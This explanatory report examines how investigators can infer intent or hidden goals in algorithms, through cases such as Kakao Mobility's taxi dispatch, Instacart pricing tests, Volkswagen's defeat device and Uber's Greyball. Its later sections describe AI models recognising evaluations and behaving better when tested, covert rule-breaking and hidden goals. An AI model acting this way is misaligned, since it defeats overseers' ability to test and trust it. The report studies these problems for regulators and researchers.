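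In this example, the company could truthfully say that it finds drivers faster and that far fewer passengers fail to get a taxi, while a regulator could just as truthfully say that taxis take longer to arrive and that independents have lost nearly all of their work. Finding a driver faster saves far less time than the longer drive adds, so the company's better argument is that more passengers get a taxi. The same is probably true of the real case, where the company saved seven seconds per call but reported a nine-point rise in successful calls.

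The example also shows how easy it is to overstate a rule's effect. Affiliated drivers would have had 80% of the rides even without the acceptance-rate rule, because independents turn down so many calls. Somebody who saw only that affiliated drivers got nearly all the rides might blame the rule for the whole gap.

### The High Court's annulment

On 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and all of the KFTC's orders, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. The law firm Yoon & Yang writes in Chambers that the court found it difficult to conclude that Kakao Mobility had discriminated. According to the firm, the court appears to have accepted that the program assigned rides based on how likely drivers were to accept, so that passengers got a taxi sooner, and that the company did not intend to favour any group.

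Kim & Chang, which represented Kakao Mobility, gives further reasons for the ruling in a sponsored article for IFLR. It says the court held that affiliated and independent drivers worked on such different terms that their treatment could not be compared. By its account, the court also found that the KFTC had failed to specify what disadvantage independents suffered, and that its figures on lost work and income reflected factors unrelated to the company's conduct. The KFTC therefore had no specific and objective evidence of harm to competition.

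The criticism of the income figures seems sound. Suppose an affiliated driver works 250 hours a month and earns 2.5 million won, while an independent driver works 150 hours and earns 1.5 million. The affiliated driver earns 1.67 times as much, well within the KFTC's range, but both earn 10,000 won an hour. Kakao Mobility had made this objection from the start. To answer it, the KFTC needed to compare drivers who worked similar hours in the same places.

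The reasoning on comparability is more debatable. Affiliated and independent drivers did work differently, and a driver who cannot refuse a call is more useful to a passenger in a hurry. But Kakao Mobility had largely created that difference by dispatching affiliated drivers automatically and showing independents the destination. If a platform can justify favoring its affiliates by citing a difference it created, it can probably justify almost any such preference.

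The KFTC appealed to the Supreme Court (Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*), and the appeal was still pending in late November 2026 (조, 2026, *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*). An in-house lawyer at a large company told the newspaper that, whatever the courts decide, the accusation had already badly damaged Kakao Mobility's reputation.

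The Supreme Court ruled in Naver Shopping after the High Court's Kakao Mobility decision, and that ruling probably makes the KFTC's appeal harder. Kakao Mobility can now cite its strict approach to intention and to picking a few algorithm changes out of many. The KFTC may have a stronger case on effects than it had in Naver Shopping, because a driver who loses calls on an app with 90% of the market has few other apps to turn to.

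The KFTC also accused Kakao Mobility of unfair trade practices, which, according to Wolters Kluwer, require less rigorous proof of competitive harm. That would help the KFTC only if the Supreme Court first accepted that the company had treated independents unfairly.

A second case against Kakao Mobility, now before the Seoul High Court, doesn't depend on a proxy. The KFTC found that the company had asked four rival franchises to share confidential business information in real time, and had blocked their drivers from ordinary calls when they refused. It fined the company 15.1 billion won. Statistics aren't needed to show that blocking rivals' drivers singles them out, so the parties can focus on why the company did it and what harm it caused.

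### Separating efficiency from favouritism

The most direct way to test whether acceptance rate is a proxy for affiliation, as suspected, is to compare independent and affiliated drivers who have the same rate and work in the same district at the same hour. The comparison can use independents who accept nearly every offer. If they get as many offers as the affiliated drivers, affiliation probably has no separate effect. If they get far fewer, acceptance rate cannot explain the gap.

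This test depends on how the company calculates acceptance rates. Kakao Mobility said some independent drivers have low rates because calls arrive while they are using another app. If the program counts an unanswered call as a refusal, two equally willing drivers can end up with different rates. That may be why the KFTC wanted the rates calculated fairly as well as applied evenly.

A clean result would also leave open whether the company meant to help its affiliates. It would show that the program used acceptance rates as the company described, but the company could have chosen acceptance rates because they favored its affiliates.

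The timing of rule changes is more direct evidence on that choice. Kakao Mobility has used acceptance rates since 2017, before its franchise existed, which is good evidence that it did not first adopt them to favour the franchise. This is weaker evidence about April 2020, because the company might have given an old factor a new purpose by giving it much more weight. According to the KFTC, the explicit priority for affiliated drivers ended in the same month. When a company drops an open preference and immediately adopts a neutral-looking rule that helps the same people, it is reasonable to suspect that the rule replaced the preference. A message from that month explaining the change would be stronger evidence of its purpose than any amount of dispatch data.

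The short-trip rule is the hardest to reconcile with the company's stated reason. Independent drivers tend to refuse short trips, and affiliated drivers cannot refuse them. A company that mainly wanted every passenger to get a taxi should have sent affiliated drivers more short trips, but the KFTC found that this one sent them fewer. This evidence against the stated reason disappears if the rule was a brief test on all taxis, so it matters a great deal when the rule applied and to which drivers.

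An investigator can also ask whether another rule would have served passengers as well with less disparity. Suppose an independent driver gets 100 offers, accepts all 20 long trips and refuses all 80 short ones. Her acceptance rate is 20%, which puts her at the back of the queue for every trip, including the long ones. A program that predicted acceptance separately for each trip would offer her the long ones and lose no time, because she always takes them.

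Kakao Mobility could fairly object that this alternative would reward drivers for refusing short trips and leave the unprofitable work to everyone else. The company may have wanted to discourage refusals as well as avoid them. The investigator might then suggest hiding the destination from independent drivers on some calls, or using acceptance rates only to choose between taxis at similar distances. The company could try each version on a random share of calls and compare waiting times, failed calls and the division of work. If one version did as well for passengers and managers rejected it because it gave affiliated drivers less, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. If every alternative left many more people without a taxi, the efficiency explanation would be much more plausible.

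US employment law tests neutral-looking rules in roughly three steps. A worker first shows that a hiring rule disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. The employer may then prove that the job requires the rule. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative with a smaller effect. No one has to prove intent, which is probably the test's main attraction. The test would therefore not satisfy a Korean court that has to find an intention to restrict competition.

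A trained dispatch program can make proxies harder to find. Engineers might remove both affiliation and acceptance rates from its inputs and train it to predict which driver will take a call. If affiliated taxis run a different version of the app, the program could learn to rely on the version number. Nobody would have chosen that proxy, and someone reading the list of inputs would not notice it unless they knew which drivers had which version. Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated drivers who are otherwise similar would still reveal the disparity.

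### Uber drivers' records of their pay

The KFTC could demand Kakao Mobility's records and staff messages. Drivers cannot, but data-protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom lets them ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. A driver can learn little about a pricing program from their own trips alone, but hundreds of drivers who pool their records can compare pay across years and with one another.

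In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023. Drivers' pay had depended mainly on time and distance, and Uber had taken a fairly steady commission. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip, and Uber's share can vary widely.

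Drivers' average hourly income, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to about £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. On a £20 fare, that would cut the driver's pay from £15 to £14.20. Drivers also waited longer for work, their pay became less predictable, and the gap between higher and lower earners widened.

Uber said that it did not recognise the figures, that it guarantees every driver at least the national living wage, and that drivers get a weekly summary showing what they and Uber each received. Neither the guarantee nor the summary contradicts the study, because average pay can fall a long way and stay above a legal minimum, and a weekly summary doesn't explain how the algorithm set the amounts. Uber could publish figures for all its British drivers, which would settle much of the dispute about outcomes.

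The sample is small for a company with tens of thousands of drivers in the country, and the drivers in it volunteered. People who join a project with union organisers may be less satisfied than most, or may work different hours. Following the same drivers over time reduces this problem, since consistently low earnings would not show up as a fall in pay. It does not remove the problem, because drivers whose pay had dropped may have been the most likely to volunteer.

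The before-and-after comparison also has the same weakness as the traffic studies in the search cases, because other things changed too. Suppose 100 drivers share 200 trips an hour, each worth £11 to the driver, so that each driver earns £22 an hour. If ten more drivers join and the number of trips stays the same, hourly income falls to £20 without any change in the algorithm. More drivers could therefore explain part of the fall in hourly income, and the longer waits as well.

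Growth in the number of drivers does not explain the rise in Uber's share as easily, because the study calculated the share per fare, not per hour. More drivers might let a company pay less per trip and still find someone to accept, but the company or its algorithm would still have to lower the pay. The larger share is therefore the study's best evidence that the pricing itself had changed to drivers' disadvantage.

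Even this is consistent with several purposes. Uber might have told its engineers to raise its margin. It might have trained the program to maximise completed trips, and the program might have done so by lowering fares in some places and pay in others. Or managers might have wanted to cover higher costs and cared little how the program did it. Any of these could increase Uber's share, and drivers' records contain only the result. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the company rewarded in training, which alternatives it tested and what its managers said about the results.

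### The Amsterdam rulings

Data-protection law entitles drivers to their records. When a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought under this law, two against Uber and one against Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because the companies ran their European data operations from there.

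The court held that Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting prices made decisions of this kind, because drivers' income depends on them. It reached a similar conclusion about Ola's earnings profiles and fraud scores of its drivers. The companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a sufficient reason to refuse. It also found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to close drivers' accounts over alleged fraud.

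In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain properly why it had closed two drivers' accounts, even though the drivers had already won the right to an explanation.

Under the rulings, a company has to tell drivers which main factors its system uses and how much they count, in enough detail for drivers to understand and check the decision. This is useful, but in a case like Kakao Mobility's, a company answering honestly would list pickup time and acceptance rate. An independent driver would learn that she should accept more calls, but not that the dispatch rule sent most of the work to affiliated drivers or whether anyone had chosen it for that reason.

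A list of factors may reveal even less about a trained pricing program. Suppose such a program learns that drivers who have accepted low offers will probably do so again, and begins to offer those drivers less. The company could truthfully list the driver's history as a factor without realising that the program uses it to hold down pay. A driver could not see this in her own records, because she does not know what the program would have offered somebody else. If two hundred drivers pooled their records, they could look for nearly identical trips at the same hour and check whether those who had accepted low offers before were offered less. They would need records of the offers they refused as well as the trips they made.

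Unlike an outsider's test, such records come from ordinary trips by people the company had no reason to treat as investigators. This matters because Uber once used a program called Greyball to mislead officials.

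## Outside tests, and systems that behave differently when inspected

People without a company's code or customer records can still use its service and record what it does. Such tests are cheap and anybody can repeat them, but they show how the system treats ordinary users only if it treats testers the same way, and it may not.

### Testing a service without its code

The simplest outside test is a matched request, a pair of requests that differ in only one respect. To find out whether the hotel site charges iPhone users more, an investigator could search for the same room at the same second from an iPhone and an Android phone. A single difference in price proves little, because websites constantly test changes on random groups of visitors, so she also needs a second iPhone. If the two iPhones get different prices as often as the iPhone and the Android phone do, the type of phone probably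 isn't the reason.

Hannak and colleagues used this kind of control in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They found that Expedia and Hotels.com sorted visitors into groups, apparently at random, and steered some of them towards more expensive hotels. The sites were probably running experiments.

Matched requests work less well on a recommendation feed, which depends on what the user has watched before. Researchers therefore set up test accounts, give each one an invented history and record what the feed shows. Amnesty International did this to TikTok in 2023 with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts interested in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times the share shown to accounts without that interest. The Paris prosecutor's office later listed an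 Amnesty report among its material for an inquiry into TikTok (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The comparison shows that the feed responded to the accounts' interests. A program that only maximised viewing time might do the same, so the comparison can't show that anyone wanted vulnerable teenagers to see such videos.

Real people's accounts are harder for a company to dismiss as artificial. But real people differ in many ways at once, and a price may change between one person's visit and the next unless volunteers shop at the same moment. Volunteers can also donate records of their ordinary use, as the Uber drivers did, or install a browser extension that logs what they see. Donated data can cover months of normal behaviour, though only for people who chose to take part.

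### Instacart's grocery prices

In September 2025 three American organisations asked volunteers to shop simultaneously on Instacart, an app that sells groceries from many chains' stores. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports what they found. (Groundwork is a think tank. Its partners were Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.)

The volunteers joined a video call, or in one case sat together in a conference room, and put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their baskets. They chose in-store pick-up or gave the store's address, so delivery distance could not affect the price. Then they sent screenshots. Across five tests, at two Target and three Safeway stores, 437 people reported prices. The researchers could use only 193 submissions, because many of the others were incomplete or showed the wrong product.

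About 74% of the products had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets differed in price by about 7%.

Groundwork calculated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that such a family spends on groceries by Instacart's figures. That is roughly the difference between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. If families move between price groups at random, most of the difference would even out over a year.

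The screenshots prove that Instacart showed different people different prices, but not why. The most alarming possibility is that it charged people according to what it knew about them. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender and income and found no statistically meaningful link with price. They could test the effect of shopping history only on the Target shoppers, because they had not collected it at the Safeway stores.

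Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal data in its price experiments, although brands that advertise on the app might use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts. The study fits that account, but it was too small to rule out modest personalisation. If basket totals typically varied by about $3 around the average and the app added 50 cents to richer shoppers' baskets, a study with 95 richer and 95 poorer shoppers would miss the surcharge about four times in five.

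Instacart's marketing is better evidence of purpose. The company told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", and claimed that its pricing software could raise the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart was therefore trying to learn what people would pay, and it had disclosed this to retailers but not to shoppers.

The study also led Instacart to disclose a practice that screenshots could not have shown. Instacart said that its retail partners set their own prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it took Target's prices from public pages, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

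A claim about discounts might be the easiest to prove. Every shopper at one Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but different shoppers saw a crossed-out "original" price of $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. These can't all have been the store's usual price, so some shoppers probably saw a partly fictitious discount. A regulator could pursue that as deception without proving what the pricing program was for.

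Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart announced the end of the programme on 22 December 2025. The FTC had begun to investigate by then, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). A company might end a programme to stop bad publicity whatever the programme's purpose, so the decision is poor evidence of that purpose.

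### The French investigation of X

French prosecutors are trying to establish that somebody manipulated the recommendation algorithm of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. This claim is much vaguer than one about prices, which are easy to compare.

Paris prosecutors received two reports on 12 January 2025 alleging that X's algorithm had served foreign interference, according to Parquet de Paris (2025). One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who complained of recent changes to the algorithm, a narrower range of voices and Musk's personal interventions. The other reportedly came from a cybersecurity director in the public administration. He described a "major modification" after which X offered a huge amount of hateful political content, according to AFP's *France probes X over claims algorithm enabled 'foreign interference'* (2025).

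Both reports, as the press described them, contain observations and suspicions but no published measurements. In July 2025 the prosecutors opened a police investigation based on their own checks, contributions from French researchers and material from public institutions. They did not say what the researchers had measured, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the original evidence was.

Public research gives some idea of what outsiders can measure. In a 2024 study of the US election campaign, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent accounts. They found that engagement jumped around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump, and that Musk's posts gained more than the others. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones. X may have changed its algorithm to help Musk and his candidate,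 but a gunman also shot at Trump that day, and interest in both men would have surged under any algorithm.

In Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), David Chavalarias, a mathematician at France's national research centre, claims more broadly that social networks make personal attacks, obscenities and negative posts spread further. He also cites a study in which seven weeks of X's recommendations increased hostility to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4% on average. That would be an important effect, but an algorithm trained only to hold people's attention could also produce it.

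A later example comes closer to evidence of hidden favoritism. La Grande Conversation's *Sarah Knafo et Elon Musk* (2026) compares two videos from January 2026, both with about 8,500 likes and almost equal numbers of comments and reposts. A video of an 85-year-old woman describing an assault in the metro had 100,000 views, while a clip from the politician Sarah Knafo's campaign rally had a million. The article argues that an algorithm rewarding engagement would have given them similar audiences.

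The rally clip got fewer than one like per hundred views, against more than eight for the other video, so based on engagement per view it should have done worse. The gap in views is odd, but paid promotion or links from other websites could explain it, since not all views come from the algorithm's recommendations. Two videos are also a very small sample, and the Korean Supreme Court's objection to picking five algorithm changes out of dozens applies here too.

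X denies the allegations. Its French director, Laurent Buanec, said in January 2025 that the company had built the algorithm to avoid offering users hateful content. In July X called the investigation "politically motivated" and refused to give the authorities its recommendation algorithm and real-time data, according to AFP's *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025). It also questioned the motives of the researchers it said the authorities planned to use, including Chavalarias. He does appear partial, because he helped launch a campaign encouraging people to leave X, and a court would do better to appoint experts without that history. But a researcher's dislike of a company doesn't make his measurements wrong, and X could use the data it is withholding to contest them.

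The case has since grown to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial generated by Grok, X's chatbot, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino did not attend voluntary interviews in April, and Musk welcomed a report that US officials had refused to help the French, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026).

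On 6 May 2026 the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that precedes any trial. Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine suspected offences. The offence that most clearly covers the original complaint is falsifying the operation of a data-processing system as part of an organised group. The judges may have to decide whether a company can falsify a system it owns and is generally free to change. According to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. No court has ruled on whether anyone manipulated the algorithm.

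### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers in the EU two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Researchers therefore no longer have to rely entirely on what they can see from outside.

The easier route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to this data without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

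The other route covers internal data. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves the project, it requires the platform to hand over the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

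Detailed rules for this second route took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of what a researcher might request include data on how a platform personalises recommendations and the results of its own experiments. In a case like X's, those would be far more useful than view counts. If the platform had tried a change on a random tenth of its users, the results would show how the change affected political content, separately from any effect of the assassination attempt.

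But the request must serve research into systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's health, or into what the platform does about them. A researcher can't use the procedure merely to find evidence for a lawsuit, although a court may later read what she publishes. Article 40 also doesn't cover AI models as such, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a large platform or search engine.

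### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a system that behaved well because it was being inspected. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The university's engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and over hills.

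Their 2014 report found that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could meet the standard outside a laboratory.

The measurements still did not prove cheating. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's next diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the emission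 controls fully only then.

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by analysing the engine-control software. They found code that checked whether the car was following an official test cycle and changed the emission controls accordingly. They also searched hundreds of other versions of the software for similar code. Their analysis explained the problem that road tests had found in two cars and helped to establish how many other cars had it.

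The law made the regulators' task easier. It defines the offence by what the software does, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to fool a laboratory. Under US rules, a defeat device is a component or program that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The rules allow exceptions, for example where the official test already covers those conditions or the engine needs protection from damage.

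The EU definition is similar, and the Court of Justice has applied it to software that doesn't recognise tests. In 2022 it held that Volkswagen software was a defeat device because it ran one of the emission controls fully only between 15°C and 33°C. Laboratory tests take place within that range, but much of Europe is colder for most of the year. The court also held that a manufacturer cannot rely on the exception for protecting the engine if the controls would be reduced for most of the year.

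Prosecutors had to prove more, because the crimes they charged concern what people knew and said. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

### Uber's Greyball

In March 2017, Mike Isaac of The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Uber showed these officials a version of its app with imaginary cars or none, and they could not get a ride. The transport bureau in Portland, Oregon, found that Uber had used Greyball against 16 officials in December 2014.

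Uber said Greyball also protected drivers from possible attackers and from competitors trying to disrupt the service. That is a legitimate use of such technology, so the program's existence proves less than the list of people it was used on. Uber soon announced it would stop using Greyball against regulators.

The legal consequences were modest. The US Department of Justice opened a criminal inquiry in 2017, but no public charges followed. That September, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence and cited the company's explanation of Greyball as one of its reasons. A court granted Uber a 15-month licence the following June, after the company had changed its management and practices.

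Officials missed rides, but they also got misleading results, which is a problem for anyone testing a service. An official who opened the app and saw no cars seemed to have good evidence that Uber was not operating nearby, but the empty screen was no evidence of that.

### Test recognition in AI models

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. In this report's earlier examples, an engineer had to write the code that changed the system's behavior during tests. A trained model can learn to change its behavior without being programmed to, because its training data contain a lot of text about AI tests and what they look like.

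In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts, some of each kind, and asked models which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Models have become much more capable since, and are probably better at this too.

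A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, found causal evidence that models are less likely to break rules covertly when they recognise a test than when they don't.

In early 2026, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw nothing egregious in its preliminary tests of the model but declined to give a formal verdict because the model so often said it was being tested. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that when it replayed a real incident, newer Claude models behaved better than an older one but also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be only partly real.

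A regulator learns less from a pass if the model can recognise the test. The usual measure of how strongly a result supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. Her test catches 90% of models that have the goal and don't recognise the test, and it wrongly fails 2% of models without the goal. A model with the goal always passes if it recognises the test.

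| | Never recognises the test | Recognises it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass with the hidden goal | 10% | 82% |
| Chance of a pass without it | 98% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of no hidden goal | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Chance of a hidden goal after a pass | 2.5% | 17% |
| Chance of a hidden goal after a failure | 92% | 69% |

If the model often recognises tests, a pass barely changes the regulator's mind. A failure is still fairly strong evidence, because a model trying to look good would have no reason to fail. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may recognise some tests without mentioning them.

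### Concealment and innocent causes

Different behaviour under test suggests concealment because an honest system usually has no reason to act differently when it is observed. The suspicion is strongest when the inspection itself triggers the difference and the difference always hides the same thing. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the cheapest hotel whenever its instructions mention an audit, and otherwise recommends hotels owned by its developer. That pattern is hard to explain unless the recommendations serve the developer.

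A system may also behave differently in a test for reasons unrelated to hiding. A diesel engine may need different settings in the cold. A shopping site may block an investigator because her automated requests look like an attack. A model may do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar problems, and do worse on unfamiliar work, without recognising that it is being tested.

A model may also recognize a test and change its behavior without having a hidden goal. It may delete an obviously invented company's files because it sees that nobody will lose anything, and so behave worse than it would in real use. Or it may take extra care when it notices that someone is checking, just as many drivers, most of whom have no hidden purpose, slow down when they see a police car.

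An investigator can separate some of these explanations by keeping the task and the stakes the same and changing only the signs that it is a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the cause is probably that it recognised the test. To call an outcome a hidden goal, she would still have to show that the changes consistently favour it. Even that may not show that anyone intended the behaviour. Investigators could infer intent at Volkswagen because people had built the software that switched behaviour during tests, but a model may behave differently under test without anyone having designed it to. A developer who discovers the difference and keeps advertising the clean test results has a much weaker defence.

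A regulator could avoid the question of purpose by copying the law on defeat devices. It could prohibit a model whose safeguards work less well in normal use than in tests, unless the developer can justify the difference. Normal use is hard to measure, though. Engineers could drive a Volkswagen on a public road with instruments in the back, but the records of what a model does in normal use mostly belong to its developer and its customers.

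## Behavioural experiments on general-purpose AI models

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, investigators may not be able to tell what its goal is, because the same behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose an airline promises that its chatbot will get passengers everything they are owed after a delay. The chatbot may have learned to do that, or it may have learned to do whatever makes passengers stop complaining. A passenger who knows that the airline owes her €250 stops complaining when she gets it, so both goals lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers only when a passenger doesn't know the rules and would be satisfied with a €50 voucher. A thousand test complaints that all cite the rules would therefore not show investigators which goal the chatbot has.

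### What behaviour can reveal in principle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its actions. In an early paper on the subject, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every behaviour is equally good for it, so such a reward fits any record of behaviour.

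*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, raises a further difficulty. An agent that perfectly pursues an outcome behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid it and gets every decision wrong. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one. An investigator therefore has to assume something about how competent the agent is. A tribunal can usually dismiss the absurd explanations with common sense, but that doesn't help in the chatbot's case, because both of its possible goals are plausible.

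Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh reached a more encouraging result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They showed that an investigator needs fairly few experiments to recover a competent agent's goal as fully as is theoretically possible, if she can choose the environments in which she observes it. This is a strong argument for experiments over passive records, though nobody can control everything that a general-purpose model might encounter.

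Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an AI system's behaviour in one setting can predict its choices in another. They made the generous assumptions that the system always picks the option it expects to score best, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where investigators watched it, and that the investigators can see the score it is trying to raise.

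In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. The investigators know how 100 typical patients respond to each treatment.

| | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients with good blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| 60 patients with poor blood pressure | 20 | 20 |

The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the 60 would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure, so B may not be the better choice, even though it looks like it. If the AI believed that A would then help all 60 and B none of them, it would expect A to help 80 patients and B 40, and would choose A. If it believed the reverse, it would expect B to help 100 patients and A 20. Both beliefs fit everything the investigators saw, so the investigators cannot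 rule out either treatment.

B's smallest possible advantage in this example is the share of patients who have good blood pressure and whom B helps, plus the share who have good blood pressure and whom A fails to help, minus one. Here that gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which is A's 40-patient lead under the first belief. Investigators can rule out A only if the result is above zero. If 90 of the 100 patients had good blood pressure, and B helped all of those and A helped half, the result would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the AI would have to choose B whatever it believed about the other ten. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to settings that closely resemble those already observed.

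Observations from several settings narrow the range of possible choices. If investigators don't know how the patients have changed, only that they have, they can't rule anything out. These are worst cases. It would be odd for an AI to expect a blood-pressure drug to make B useless, and a doctor could explain why.

The assumption that investigators can see the score is the hardest to accept in a dispute about a hidden goal, because the score is what the parties disagree about. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something other than the visible score. If investigators know that the two usually go together, they can still narrow down what the AI might do, though less precisely. If they know nothing about how the two are related, they can't narrow it down at all. A claimant who wants to predict what such an AI will do in a new setting therefore needs some other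 evidence of its goal.

A claimant can at least measure how strongly a system's choices favour a particular outcome. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient", which compares the probability that a system brings about an outcome with the lowest and highest probabilities it could have achieved. If the airline's chatbot could have settled anywhere from 10% to 90% of complaints with a voucher, and it settled 74% that way, the quotient is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.8. Despite its name, the quotient doesn't establish intention. If vouchers always make conversations shorter, short conversations will get the same quotient, and a claimant can't tell from it which of the two the chatbot is aiming for.

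### Three levels of evidence

People often move quickly from what an AI model did to claims about what it wanted. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence to prevent this. The airline examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What it establishes | Airline example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
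| Behavioural | The model does something at a measured rate under stated conditions | It offers vouchers to 70% of test passengers who don't cite the rules | Monitoring, further investigation, disclosure |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has an effect that matters in realistic use | Real passengers accept the vouchers and lose money | Restrictions on deployment, regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | A specific cause produces the behaviour | The offer changes when only the passenger's apparent knowledge changes, and other explanations fail | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

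A study doesn't have to go through the levels in order, and the level it needs depends on its claim. If the airline promised passengers everything they were owed, the first two levels would usually be enough to show that the promise was misleading. Showing that the chatbot has learned to hold down payouts requires the third. Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often use words such as "deception", which imply the third level, when their methods reach only the first.

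Even the first level can be hard to reach, because researchers usually get another AI model to score the answers. Gupta and colleagues retrained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and colours, then asked it open-ended questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and an answer below 30 counted as misaligned. The judge rated 3.7% of the coherent answers as misaligned. For the same set of answers, the figure was 9.6% when scores of exactly 30 also counted, and 12.9% when a newer judge model was used with this looser rule.

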